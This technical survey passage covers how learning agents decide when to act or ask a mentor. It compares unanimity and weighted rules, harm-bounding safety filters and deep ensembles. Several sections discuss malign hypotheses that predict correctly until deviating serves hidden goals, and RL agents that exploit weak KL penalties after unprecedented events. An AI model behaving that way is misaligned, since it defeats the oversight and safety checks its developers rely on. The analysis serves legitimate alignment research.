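The method uses *brackets*, which are pairs of labelling functions, one lower and one upper, where the upper function labels positive every input that the lower one does. A hypothesis is inside the bracket if it always lies between the two. For thresholds, the lower function might label inputs positive from 0.45 upwards and the upper one from 0.42 upwards, so the bracket contains all thresholds from 0.42 to 0.45. Each bracket defines an expert that answers where its two functions agree and abstains where they differ. In this example, the expert answers "positive" from 0.45 upwards and "negative" below 0.42, and abstains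 in between.

Whenever an expert answers, it gives the same answer as every hypothesis inside its bracket. So it never makes a mistake that those hypotheses don't make, even on a hostile input with an arbitrary label. The learner doesn't know which bracket contains the best hypothesis, so it combines many experts:

1. Divide the rounds into blocks, and abstain throughout the first.
2. At the start of each later block, construct brackets that together contain every hypothesis, with the two functions of each bracket coinciding on all past inputs. Give the experts equal weights.
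3. In each round, pick an expert at random according to the weights and do what it does.
4. When the label arrives, lower the weight of every expert that answered wrongly. Experts that abstained keep theirs.

After 1,000 different inputs on a line, each gap between neighbours can serve as a bracket, and each expert abstains in only one gap. Injected inputs only make the gaps narrower. The learner doesn't have to work out which past inputs were ordinary, because the two functions agree on all of them. If enough of them were ordinary, the functions will rarely differ on the next ordinary input.

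With a suitable block length, the abstentions on ordinary inputs and the mistakes beyond those of the best hypothesis both grow as about T^(2/3). In the realizable case, both grow as about √T. These rates hold for half-spaces and for neural networks built from threshold units, even against an adversary that reacts to the learner. But some classes of VC dimension 2 need arbitrarily many brackets, and for half-spaces the number of brackets grows as T raised to a power proportional to the number of features, so listing all the experts is feasible only for small problems. As with noisy labels, the best hypothesis may often be wrong.

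The table compares the main bounds on mistakes plus abstentions on ordinary inputs. The bounds omit constants, and those in the rows for an unknown distribution also omit logarithms.

| Result | Ordinary distribution | Other assumptions | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | known | realizability | d² log T |
| Blanchard and colleagues | known | realizability | d log T |
| Edelman and Goel | unknown | realizability, half-planes | T^(2/3) |
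| Yu and Blanchard | unknown | realizability, injections fixed in advance | d² · T^(3/4) |
| Blanchard and colleagues | unknown | realizability, injections fixed in advance | √(dT) |
| Montasser | unknown | few brackets suffice | T^(2/3) beyond the best hypothesis |

### The price of not knowing the distribution

If an agent handles 100 million inputs instead of one million, the bound for a known distribution grows by a third, while the unavoidable error for an unknown distribution grows tenfold. Even that error falls as a share of all inputs, from roughly 0.1% to 0.01%.

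The learner has to find out when it was wrong, as in KWIK learning with a few permitted mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that predicts which way a program will branch and soon finds out whether it was right. Their bounds still hold, up to constants and a small extra term, if the learner sees no label after abstaining. By contrast, an agent with a mentor gets an answer when it asks but may get no feedback after it acts.

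Knowing the distribution is a strong assumption. Edelman and Goel point out that the algorithm by Goel and colleagues needs exact probabilities, and that estimating them directly would take a number of clean samples that grows as T raised to a power proportional to d. How well a smaller sample would work is an open question.

Designers can partly choose which inputs to call ordinary. In CoinRun they can generate as many training levels as they like, so they could call those levels ordinary and treat everything else as injected. The agent would then have the small mistake bound on all levels and would almost never abstain on the training levels, but it could abstain on every level with a moved coin without penalty. To limit abstentions on those levels too, the designers would have to include them in the ordinary distribution, which would require knowing before deployment where the coins will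 be.

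## Choosing the rule: unanimity or weighted agreement

Unlike the unanimity rule, a weighted rule lets the agent act when only improbable hypotheses disagree. Suppose four hypotheses survive the training data: A with a weight of 0.90, B with 0.06, C with 0.03 and D with 0.01. The table compares the unanimity rule with a rule that requires 95% agreement.

| Hypotheses that disagree with A | Weight behind A's answer | Unanimity rule | 95% rule |
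|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | acts | acts |
| D | 0.99 | asks | acts |
| C | 0.97 | asks | acts |
| C and D | 0.96 | asks | acts |
| B | 0.94 | asks | asks |
| B, C and D | 0.90 | asks | asks |

The 95% rule never acts against B, so if the weights are accurate, the chance that it ever acts against the true hypothesis is at most 4%, the combined weight of C and D. But if D is true, the agent makes a mistake whenever D alone disagrees, and because it doesn't ask, it may never find out.

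With more hypotheses, the risk can be much larger. For example, an agent might have 100 hypotheses, each with a weight of 0.01, and face 100 inputs, with a different hypothesis disagreeing with the other 99 on each input. Under the 95% rule, the agent acts on all 100 inputs and makes exactly one mistake, whichever hypothesis is true. The error rate is 1%, but if that mistake is catastrophic, the agent is certain to cause a catastrophe.

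The unanimity rule makes no mistakes in either case. It needs at most three questions for the four hypotheses and 99 for the hundred. Both numbers are probably manageable for the agent, but larger classes can require far too many questions.

### Where the weights come from

A rule could count hypotheses instead of weighting them, but the count depends on how the designers write down the class. When D dissents, the count is three to one. If the class contains D as three programs that differ only in their variable names, the count becomes three to three, although the problem is the same. The weighted rule's decision doesn't change if D's weight of 0.01 is split among the three copies. Copies don't affect the unanimity rule either, because a single answer eliminates all of them.

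The problem with weights is that they carry over errors in the prior. By Bayes' rule, a hypothesis's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it assigned to the data. Deterministic hypotheses that fit all the data assigned it the same probability, so training doesn't change their relative weights. If a prior makes "go right" 90 times as likely as "get the coin", the ratio is still 90 to 1 after a million ordinary CoinRun levels. At the ledge, an agent using the 95% rule then runs past the coin, because 98.9% of the weight favors going right.

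In the 2016 MIRI talk on machine learning and AI risk, Jessica Taylor considered a condition that limits how wrong the prior can be. Let Q be the agent's prior and P the unknown correct one. The *grain-of-truth* condition requires, for every labelling function f,

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k

This means that Q is a mixture in which P has a share of 1/k, so one component of the agent's beliefs is right, although the agent doesn't know which. Any event is therefore at most k times as likely under P as under Q. If Q gives a 1% chance that the agent will ever overrule the true hypothesis, and k is 5, the chance under P is at most 5%. The less the designers trust their prior, the larger k is and the less often the agent can safely overrule anything. With no limit on k, only unanimity is safe. Taylor reported early results suggesting that a system can do fairly well under this condition and still avoid catastrophes,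 at least in some cases such as online supervised learning.

### When errors have a finite price

Unanimity makes sense if no error is acceptable. In *Answer or Abstain*, Jiang (2026) calculated how much the option to abstain can reduce expected loss when the penalty for an error is K times the penalty for an abstention. The analysis assumes realizability and inputs drawn from a single distribution, and compares the worst-case expected loss of the best learner that can abstain with that of the best learner that always answers. If K is at most 2, the two losses are equal. For larger K, abstention can reduce the loss by a factor of at most K/2.

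How much of this reduction is achievable depends on the hypothesis class. For thresholds, the factor grows in proportion to K. For rules that check one of many features, it grows only with the logarithm of K. For intervals and half-planes, it stays below a constant no matter how large K is, once there are enough examples.

The difference comes from two kinds of ambiguity. If the label of a new input is as uncertain as a coin toss, guessing has an expected loss of K/2, while abstaining has a loss of 1. But if the hypotheses share a default answer and each has one exception, as with "get the coin, except in level i", the current input is unlikely to be the exception. In Jiang's hardest case, the probability that it is the exception is 1/K, so giving the default answer has an expected loss of 1, the same as abstaining.

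For intervals with 1,000 examples and errors 10 times as bad as abstentions (K = 10), Jiang's bounds imply that a learner can keep its expected loss to 2% without ever abstaining. If the true interval is very narrow, the unanimity rule may abstain on every input, which is a loss of 100%. The guarantee for always answering becomes that poor only when an error is about 500 times as bad as an abstention. So when goals have rare exceptions and errors are moderately bad, acting despite some disagreement among the goals can be much better than asking, as long as new inputs resemble the training data.

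### An imitator that uses the lowest probability

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use weights to decide which hypotheses matter and then require agreement among those. Their agent imitates a demonstrator, who is also its mentor. The demonstrator may choose actions at random, and the environment never resets, so a mistake can have lasting consequences. The hypotheses are policies that the demonstrator might be following. At each step, the agent does the following:

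1. Rank the policies by their posterior weight, based on the actions the demonstrator has chosen so far.
2. Keep each policy whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept policy assigns to it.
4. With the probability left over, ask the demonstrator to choose the action.

For the weights 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the ratios in step 2 are 1, 0.0625, 0.0303 and 0.01. With α = 0.05 the agent keeps A and B, and with α = 0.005 it keeps all four.

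Suppose the imitator keeps two policies, one giving two possible actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other giving them 0.5 and 0.5. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it takes the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.4, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining 0.1. If both policies gave 0.5 and 0.5, it would never ask, because the policies would agree and the only remaining uncertainty would be the demonstrator's own randomness. If each policy gave probability 1 to a different action, both minimum probabilities would be 0 and the imitator would always ask. For deterministic policies, the method is therefore the unanimity rule applied to the kept policies.

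As long as the demonstrator's true policy is among those kept, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. But the demonstrator also acts when asked, so the action's total probability can be slightly higher. If the second policy in the example is the true one, the first action has a total probability of 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, instead of 0.5. In general, an action can become at most 1 + θ times as likely, where θ is the probability of asking. These factors multiply over a long run, so a guarantee about whole histories also requires that the imitator's questions become rare.

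Cohen and colleagues prove that they do. Let w be the prior weight of the true policy. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true policy is always among those kept, so for w = 0.001, an α of 0.00001 gives 99%. A smaller α makes the agent safer, but it also keeps more policies and asks more often. For |A| possible actions, the bound on asking is

E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

where the sum runs over the agent's entire lifetime. Since the sum is finite, θ must approach 0, although the agent may never stop asking altogether.

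The main theorem is about events that the demonstrator would be unlikely to cause. Let p be the probability of such an event within t steps if the demonstrator always acted, and let s be the right-hand side of the bound above. For very small p, the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true policy is always among those kept is at most approximately

t² · s / (ln(1/p))³

This bound approaches 0 as p does, so the imitator is unlikely to cause any disaster that the demonstrator was sufficiently unlikely to cause, and the designers never have to define "disaster". But the logarithm makes the bound very weak. Even if w is 0.5, α is 0.005 and there are only two actions, s is 960 million. Over 1,000 steps, the bound is then informative only for events with p below about 10^−43,000.

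The imitator did much better than its bounds in a simulation by Cohen and colleagues. A travel agent chose types of restaurants for three fussy clients, and a client would quit if the choices clearly didn't match their preferences. The imitator considered 531,441 policies, with α = 10^−14. There were 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and about three eighths of the steps called for a recommendation. The imitator asked 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. The bound on the sum of θ³ for these settings is about 2 × 10^50. But the simulation met the realizability assumption exactly, which a model of a real travel agent would not. Designers of a real imitator would also have to guess w to set α, and Cohen and colleagues give no general advice on how to guess w.

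### What averaging permits

A simpler imitator would average the policies by weight. If D would take an action with probability 1 and no other policy would ever take it, the average gives that action a probability of 0.01. The lowest-probability rule gives it 0 if D and at least one other policy are kept.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how another system could exploit the 1%. Developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning but penalise it for departing from a base model that only predicts text. The penalty is a *KL divergence*. If the trained model always takes a particular action, the penalty is log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the base model's probability for that action. With q = 0.01, the penalty is only 6.6 bits.

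The paper proves that a penalty of this kind hardly constrains an agent in new situations if the base model is an ideal Bayesian average. For every policy in the average, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and maximises reward from then on. If describing the switch takes 50 extra bits of program, a prior that halves the weight for each bit of length gives the altered policy at least 2^−50 times the weight of the original. Training data can't lower this ratio because the two policies make the same predictions until the event happens. After the event, the agent can pursue nearly maximal reward with a total penalty of about 50 bits, regardless of how the humans in the training data would have behaved.

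Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model against the base model Mixtral. The base model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the trained agent exploited this. The results were bad but not catastrophic. They propose using the 2021 imitator as the base model instead. A policy that no data can rule out makes additional actions possible under averaging, but under the lowest-probability rule it can only prevent actions and cause questions. The 2021 imitator requires too much computation to run exactly, so they could not test this remedy.

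### Malign hypotheses

Even hypotheses that can only cause questions may do harm if there are enough of them. The comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an online post presenting the 2021 imitator, were largely about *malign* hypotheses. A malign hypothesis is a model that contains an agent with its own goals. It predicts the demonstrator correctly until a wrong prediction would serve those goals.

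Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a difficult case with N decisions and N equally likely hypotheses, one of which is true. On one unknown decision, all the bad hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single bad hypothesis claims that the correct action would be catastrophic, and the rest agree with the true one. Each time, the agent sees one hypothesis opposing all the others and can't tell whether the lone one is right. It therefore has to ask about all N decisions, or 1/p(truth) questions, where p(truth) is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. For a realistic model of a human, p(truth) would be astronomically small.

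Michael Cohen agreed that no method could do better in this case, and that the bound in the paper was worse still, but considered the case implausible. He expected that most wrong hypotheses would make ordinary mistakes at first, so each answer might eliminate half of them, and the number of questions would grow only with the logarithm of 1/p(truth). Once only competent hypotheses were left, the probability of the true one would depend on how it compared with the malign ones. Cohen also expected many malign hypotheses to make wrong predictions at the same few moments, when these would have the most influence, so one question at such a moment would eliminate all of them. Christiano replied that a competent malign hypothesis would avoid making wrong predictions when the agent was likely to ask.

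### Kosoy's rule

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the learning theory of alignment, answered Christiano's example with a different weighted rule. It assumes two possible actions, 0 and 1, and deterministic hypotheses. The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, so the agent discards everything below δ at the start. The malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε. On each round:

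1. Add up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and of those that predict 1.
2. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or if the other is zero, take the action with the larger total.
3. Otherwise ask, and remove the hypotheses that were wrong.

Malign hypotheses can shift the difference between the totals by at most ε. When one side leads by more than ε, it would also lead if the class contained no malign hypotheses. Kosoy assumes that a predictor without malign hypotheses is safe, so following the leading side is safe in that case.

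The agent asks only when the totals are nearly equal. While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, each answer therefore removes about half of it, and after about log₂(1/ε) questions the remaining weight is close to ε. Each survivor has a weight of at least δ, so about ε/δ hypotheses are left, and each further question removes at least one. The total is roughly

log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this is about 7 + 10 = 17 questions, while the unanimity rule could need 999. The weighted rule never rescales the original weights, so it becomes stricter as hypotheses are ruled out. Once the total weight of the remaining hypotheses falls below ε, neither side can lead by enough, so the agent acts only when those hypotheses all agree.

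In Christiano's example with N = 100, ε is 0.99 and δ is 0.01, so Kosoy's rule needs about 99 questions. The rule doesn't save questions if malign hypotheses greatly outweigh the true one.

The rule also doesn't address ordinary goal ambiguity. With the four weights from the beginning and ε = 0.01, the agent follows A even when B, C and D all disagree, because A's weight of 0.90 exceeds their combined 0.10 by more than ε. If A is "go right" and B is "get the coin", the agent runs past the coin, although neither hypothesis is malign. The designers could prevent this by treating every unintended goal as malign, but then ε would be 0.94 and the agent would ask whenever B disagreed with A, which would make the rule almost as demanding as unanimity.

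### The disputed ratio

Christiano accepted Kosoy's argument about the number of questions needed when humans are deterministic. But if humans act partly at random, malign hypotheses can distort the probabilities slightly each time, and Christiano expected that case to need about (ε/δ)² questions. In the example above, the second term would rise from 10 questions to 100.

The larger worry was that ε/δ itself might be 2^100 or more. Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of length, this happens if the malign hypotheses can be 100 bits shorter than the true one. Christiano did not find such a gap surprising for models a trillion bits long. About 2^100 malign variants could then each have at least the weight of the true hypothesis. Variants that deviate at different moments need separate questions, whereas one answer would remove all exact copies.

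Cohen doubted that malign hypotheses would be shorter. A malign hypothesis has to compute both the right prediction and when to deviate from it, so the part that computes the right prediction should be a shorter program. Christiano replied that a short program can generate a longer one and then run it, so the whole malign program can be shorter than the part that computes the right prediction.

Kosoy proposed changing the prior. A hypothesis about the world must specify the laws of physics and which part of the resulting universe produces the agent's data. A malign hypothesis might need fewer bits for the second part, for instance if it describes a universe whose inhabitants deliberately simulate important decisions. Kosoy's prior gives every hypothesis a large fixed allowance for the second part, which would remove this advantage. Christiano thought an attacker could exploit any remaining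 flaw in the prior, but Kosoy expected most flaws to favour or penalise the true and malign hypotheses equally.

They also disagreed about how much computation this would take. Christiano expected efficient methods, such as training a neural network, to run one hypothesis most of the time, so running all the serious competitors would multiply the computation by about ε/δ. Kosoy thought that an efficient algorithm could probably consider several plausible hypotheses, because a malign hypothesis is itself an efficient program that considers both itself and the world it tries to influence. Kosoy had only speculative ideas about how to do this with neural networks.

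### Planning for the worst case

The 2021 imitator can at best match its demonstrator. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that pursues reward and can do better than its mentor. The agent adds models of the world to a set, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior probability exceeds β. With the four weights and β = 0.95, it keeps A and B. It then finds each plan's worst-case value, which is the lowest expected reward under any kept model, and chooses the plan for which this value is highest. The agent asks the mentor to act if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, or if a model of the mentor and a model of the world, both drawn at random from its beliefs, predict that the mentor would earn clearly more.

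A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an unprecedented event by itself. For any such event E, there is a model that matches the true world until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after. Observations can't distinguish this model from the truth before E, so its weight remains a fixed fraction of the true model's weight. If the agent keeps this model, any plan that causes E immediately has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The same construction defeated the averaging imitator, but here the extra model makes the agent more cautious.

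If w is the prior weight of the true world, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w)

For c = 0.001 and w = 0.01, keeping this below 1% requires β = 0.9999999. The theorem covers harmless new events as well as disasters, so a very pessimistic agent waits for its mentor to try anything new first. Even so, Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that the probability of it asking the mentor approaches zero. They give no bound on how long this takes.

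The agent can outperform the mentor rather than just copy it. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

### Bounding the probability of harm

A safety filter can use the same caution to check actions that another system proposes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the hypotheses to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory. If the committee averages its estimates of the probability of harm, the other members can pull the average below the correct estimate. The highest estimate is never below the correct one.

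Suppose the probability of harm from an action is 0.1% under A, B and C and 90% under D. The weighted average is about 1%, so a filter that blocks actions above 5% would allow this one. A filter that uses the highest estimate would block it. To prevent absurd theories from blocking actions, the paper applies the highest-estimate rule only to theories that pass the α test from the 2021 imitator. With α = 0.005, D passes and the filter blocks the action, but with α = 0.02, D fails and the filter allows it. Suppose α is below δ · w, where w is again the prior weight of the true theory and δ is now the permitted failure probability. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest remaining estimate is never below the true probability of harm for any action.

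Bengio and colleagues tested the filter on a game with ten levers whose payouts depend on a hidden list of ten binary features. The game ends in an explosion if a single payout is too high. With α near 1, the filter rarely blocked anything and explosions were common. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything. At values in between, it did about as well as a filter that used the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, so a 90% guarantee needs an α below 0.0001, towards the values that leave the agent able to do very little.

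The game suited averaging because the researchers drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. The average is accurate in that case, whereas the highest estimate is mainly useful when the prior is wrong. The paper lists excessive caution as an open problem, since some simple theories may classify harmless actions as harmful regardless of the data. One suggestion is to have a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour.

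This work led to a proposal called Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) bases it on a posterior that favours simple theories that fit the data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter that withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm by at least a set amount, compared with withholding it. The estimate averages over all theories in the posterior, so a theory that correctly predicts harm may have little effect if it has little weight.

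Their theorem is about whether training might produce a predictor that underestimates harm. It bounds the probability of a dangerous predictor by

C · R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training increases such a share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a filter for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% probability, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. But errors with a common cause aren't independent, and a predictor that had learned the wrong concept of harm could make all of them. The theorem doesn't require independence, but neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice.

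The theorem also defines danger by the exact Bayesian posterior, so it doesn't cover hazards that the posterior underestimates. Bengio and colleagues have to assume separately that a predictor equal to the exact posterior would be safe behind the filter. Christiano worried that malign hypotheses might dominate that posterior, in which case a predictor would become more dangerous as it got closer to the posterior.

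## How much of the consistent set a neural ensemble covers

The rules for weighing hypotheses assume that the agent can list them. For neural networks, the usual substitute is to train an ensemble and compare its members. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed this as a way to measure a network's uncertainty. A *deep ensemble* takes four steps:

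1. Choose one architecture and one training set.
2. Start the network from random weights and train it on the whole set, taking the examples in random order.
3. Repeat step 2 with different random seeds until there are M networks.
4. Give each new input to all M networks and average their predicted probabilities.

*Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) reports that in the original experiments, five networks were much better than one, and going beyond ten added little. Computation grows in proportion to M, and five is still a common choice, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. But these numbers are based on the quality of the averaged prediction, whereas an agent that looks for goal ambiguity would compare the M answers before averaging them. Finding a goal that training rarely produces can take far more runs.

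### What agreement among runs proves

If two networks fit the training data but give different answers on an input, the input is in the disagreement region, because both networks are consistent hypotheses. This is the two-fit test, except that the second hypothesis was found by chance instead of by search. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because every training run may have found the same solution even when the input is in the disagreement region. An ensemble whose networks all fit the data can only underestimate the disagreement region, so an agent that relies on it will ask too rarely.

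Suppose a training run learns the alternative goal with probability p, independently of the other runs. Then M runs all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^M

For p = 1%, ten runs miss the alternative about 90% of the time, and 299 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

| Share of runs that learn the alternative | Chance that 5 runs all miss it | Chance that 10 runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
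|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 99% | 2,995 |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | no number is enough |

The same formula gives an upper limit on p when all the runs agree. With 95% confidence, p is below 45% after five runs, below 26% after ten and below 3% after a hundred. So five networks could all agree at the ledge in CoinRun even if the training procedure produces a network that learns "get the coin" in 40% of runs.

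The probability p describes the training procedure and may have little to do with how plausible the alternative goal is. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a simple epidemic model that has a transmission rate β and a number of days D for which people stay infectious. Data from early in an outbreak determine only the growth rate of infections, β − 1/D. If that rate is 0.2 per day, then D = 1 with β = 1.2 fits as well as D = 10 with β = 0.3, but infections peak at about 1.5% of the population in the first case and about 30% in the second. The pair that the fitting procedure settles on depends on the value of D it starts from, and when D'Amour and colleagues changed the distribution of starting values, the distribution of forecasts changed too. Ten runs that all started near D = 10 would agree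 closely, even though the data support the D = 1 forecast equally well.

### How much runs differ

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. They looked for this in image recognition, medicine and language processing, and found it in all three. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points.

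They also tested the networks on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, and compared the 50 copies with 30 versions of a larger model, BiT. All the BiT versions started from one pretrained network and differed only in their further training (fine-tuning) on ImageNet. The last column of the table follows from the two before it. If each network is wrong on 74% of images and two of them disagree on 51%, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 23%.

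| Networks and test images | Average error rate | Disagreement between two networks | Same wrong answer, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 24% | 16% | 8% |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 74% | 51% | 23% |
| BiT, ImageNet | 14% | 6% | 7% |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 48% | 25% | 23% |

Disagreement rises on the unfamiliar images, as it should. But an agent that acted whenever two of the ResNet-50 copies agreed would act on 49% of the ObjectNet images and be wrong on at least 47% of those. With two BiT networks, it would act on 75% and be wrong on at least 30% of those. More networks would catch some of these errors, though D'Amour and colleagues describe even their larger ensembles as a conservative indicator of what the data leave open, not an exhaustive search.

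The random seed can also determine which of two recognisable rules a network learns. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All runs began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small final layer. On ordinary test sentences, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

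In the training data, a sentence made up of words from another sentence usually follows from it, so a network can do well by checking for shared words and ignoring grammar. McCoy and colleagues tested for this shortcut with pairs of sentences that swap subject and object. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66% across training runs, so some networks had learned to use word order much more than others. If an ensemble included both kinds of network, their disagreement on these pairs would reveal the ambiguity.

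Disagreement among the networks would not have revealed the same shortcut in passive sentences. A network that ignores grammar labels "The student was stopped by the doctor" as implying that the student stopped the doctor. No run scored above 4% on such pairs, and the average was 1%. Five of these networks would therefore agree on the wrong answer for more than 90% of the passive pairs, and an agent that acted whenever they agreed would act on those wrong answers.

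Even on ordinary sentences, all 100 runs got 526 of the 9,815 test examples wrong, and all 100 got 6,526 right. An agent that acted only when all 100 agreed would answer between 66% and 72% of the examples, with an error rate of at most 7.5%, about half that of a single network. Some of those errors are probably mistakes in the dataset's labels. Requiring unanimity therefore helps on familiar inputs, but the error rate is still far from the zero that a complete version space would guarantee.

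*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) helps explain why seeds matter so much. It examines the *loss landscape*, in which each setting of the weights is a location and its height is the training loss. Runs from different random starts ended in different low regions and computed clearly different functions, while snapshots from a single run gave similar predictions even when their weights were far apart. The study also measured how far predictions diverged when networks trained on CIFAR-10 were given house numbers from SVHN, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. The score was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.153 for snapshots of one run and 0.034 for networks made by adding a simple kind of random noise to one solution.

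Many methods avoid repeated training by varying one trained network, for instance by switching off random units. Fort and colleagues found that such variants stay close to the original function. Even fully independent training runs were less diverse than they could have been at their level of accuracy. The seed controls both the initial weights and the order of the data, and the initial weights had more effect.

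*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a finding by Juneja and colleagues that McCoy's runs which handled word order relatively well lie in a different basin of the loss landscape from those which relied on shared words. A few snapshots from one basin would therefore not have revealed the other rule.

### When every run learns the simplest rule

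p can be 0 even when the alternative fits the data perfectly, and then no number of runs is enough. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made pictures by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero above a car in one class and a one above a truck in the other. Classifying by the digit and classifying by the vehicle both fit these data. Four architectures learned to use only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random had no effect on their predictions, although one of the architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify by the vehicle alone.

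These networks all give the answer for "car" when shown a zero above a truck. That picture is in the disagreement region, but an ensemble of the networks shows no disagreement on it, even when it mixes the four architectures.

The researchers also tested ensembles directly on artificial data, where they could define a feature's simplicity exactly, by how few straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. One dataset had a simple feature that was too noisy to allow more than 75% accuracy, along with many complex features that predicted the label perfectly, with the classes alternating across seven bands. Every network used the simple, noisy feature. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks stayed at 75% because all their members failed on the same examples. In another dataset, where all the features were equally complex, the networks used different ones, and ensembles of five and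 ten improved accuracy by about 15% and 20%.

So varying the random seed samples well among rules that are about equally easy to learn, but poorly between an easy rule and a hard one. This is a problem for goals because the easy rule may well be the unintended one, like "go right" in CoinRun. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues only conjecture that their result holds widely. They used small networks and data designed to bring out the effect, and the BERT runs show that natural data can leave two rules close enough in difficulty that the seed determines which one the network learns.

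*Effective Version Space Reduction for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Chiotellis and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the full version space from the *samplable* one, which contains only the hypotheses that training reaches. The paper estimates the samplable space with 20 networks at a time. On four image datasets, the correct labelling was usually outside this space. The networks showed *wrong agreement*, meaning that they all gave the same incorrect answer on some inputs. Increasing the number of networks from 20 to 40 made no significant difference.

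On a dataset of small pictures of clothing, with 1,000 randomly chosen labels, the error rate was 16% but two networks disagreed on only 7.6% of the pictures, so they shared more than half of their errors. With more labels, the networks agreed on wrong answers less often, but the improvement was slow on some datasets, and no method of choosing which labels to request controlled these shared errors directly. An agent that asks only where its networks disagree has the same problem, because the answers it gets can correct shared errors only as a side effect of retraining.

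### Larger networks and Bayesian sampling

The money spent training five networks could instead train one network that is about five times as expensive, which might be a better use of it. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) splits an ensemble's uncertainty into the variance between its members and the members' average individual uncertainty, much like the entropy split. As others had found, the variance was higher on unfamiliar images, but the individual networks were also less certain about those images. Among images with the same individual uncertainty, the networks disagreed almost exactly as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones.

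Abe and colleagues then compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger, equally accurate network. The two improved on a single small network for mostly the same images, and their gains had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar data and 0.76 on a shifted test set. They found no reason, apart from practical convenience, to prefer an ensemble to a suitable larger network.

This conclusion goes too far for goal ambiguity, because the output of one network, however large, can't show that another goal also fits the data. In the experiment, confident networks disagreed with each other no more often on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, so an ensemble can't be counted on to produce such disagreements. But the unfamiliar images were new or corrupted photographs, and nobody had chosen them to separate two rules, as a moved coin does. McCoy's pairs with subject and object swapped are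 closer to that situation, and models trained with different seeds did differ on them.

Abe and colleagues also warn against treating the networks as samples from the Bayesian posterior. They show that with exact Bayesian inference, disagreement does rise on unfamiliar inputs, even at a fixed level of noise. The weighted rules need posterior weights, and an agent can't simply use the share of runs that learned each goal as those weights.

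*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov et al., 2021) compared deep ensembles with samples drawn from the posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method simulates a particle moving over the loss landscape and, if it runs long enough, visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. Every step uses the whole training set, and the researchers spread the work over hundreds of specialised processors. The predictions of deep ensembles were distinct from those of the posterior, but closer to them than those of standard variational inference, a popular approximation that takes less computation. The Bayesian networks generalised surprisingly poorly when the data shifted, so the exact method did not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs either.

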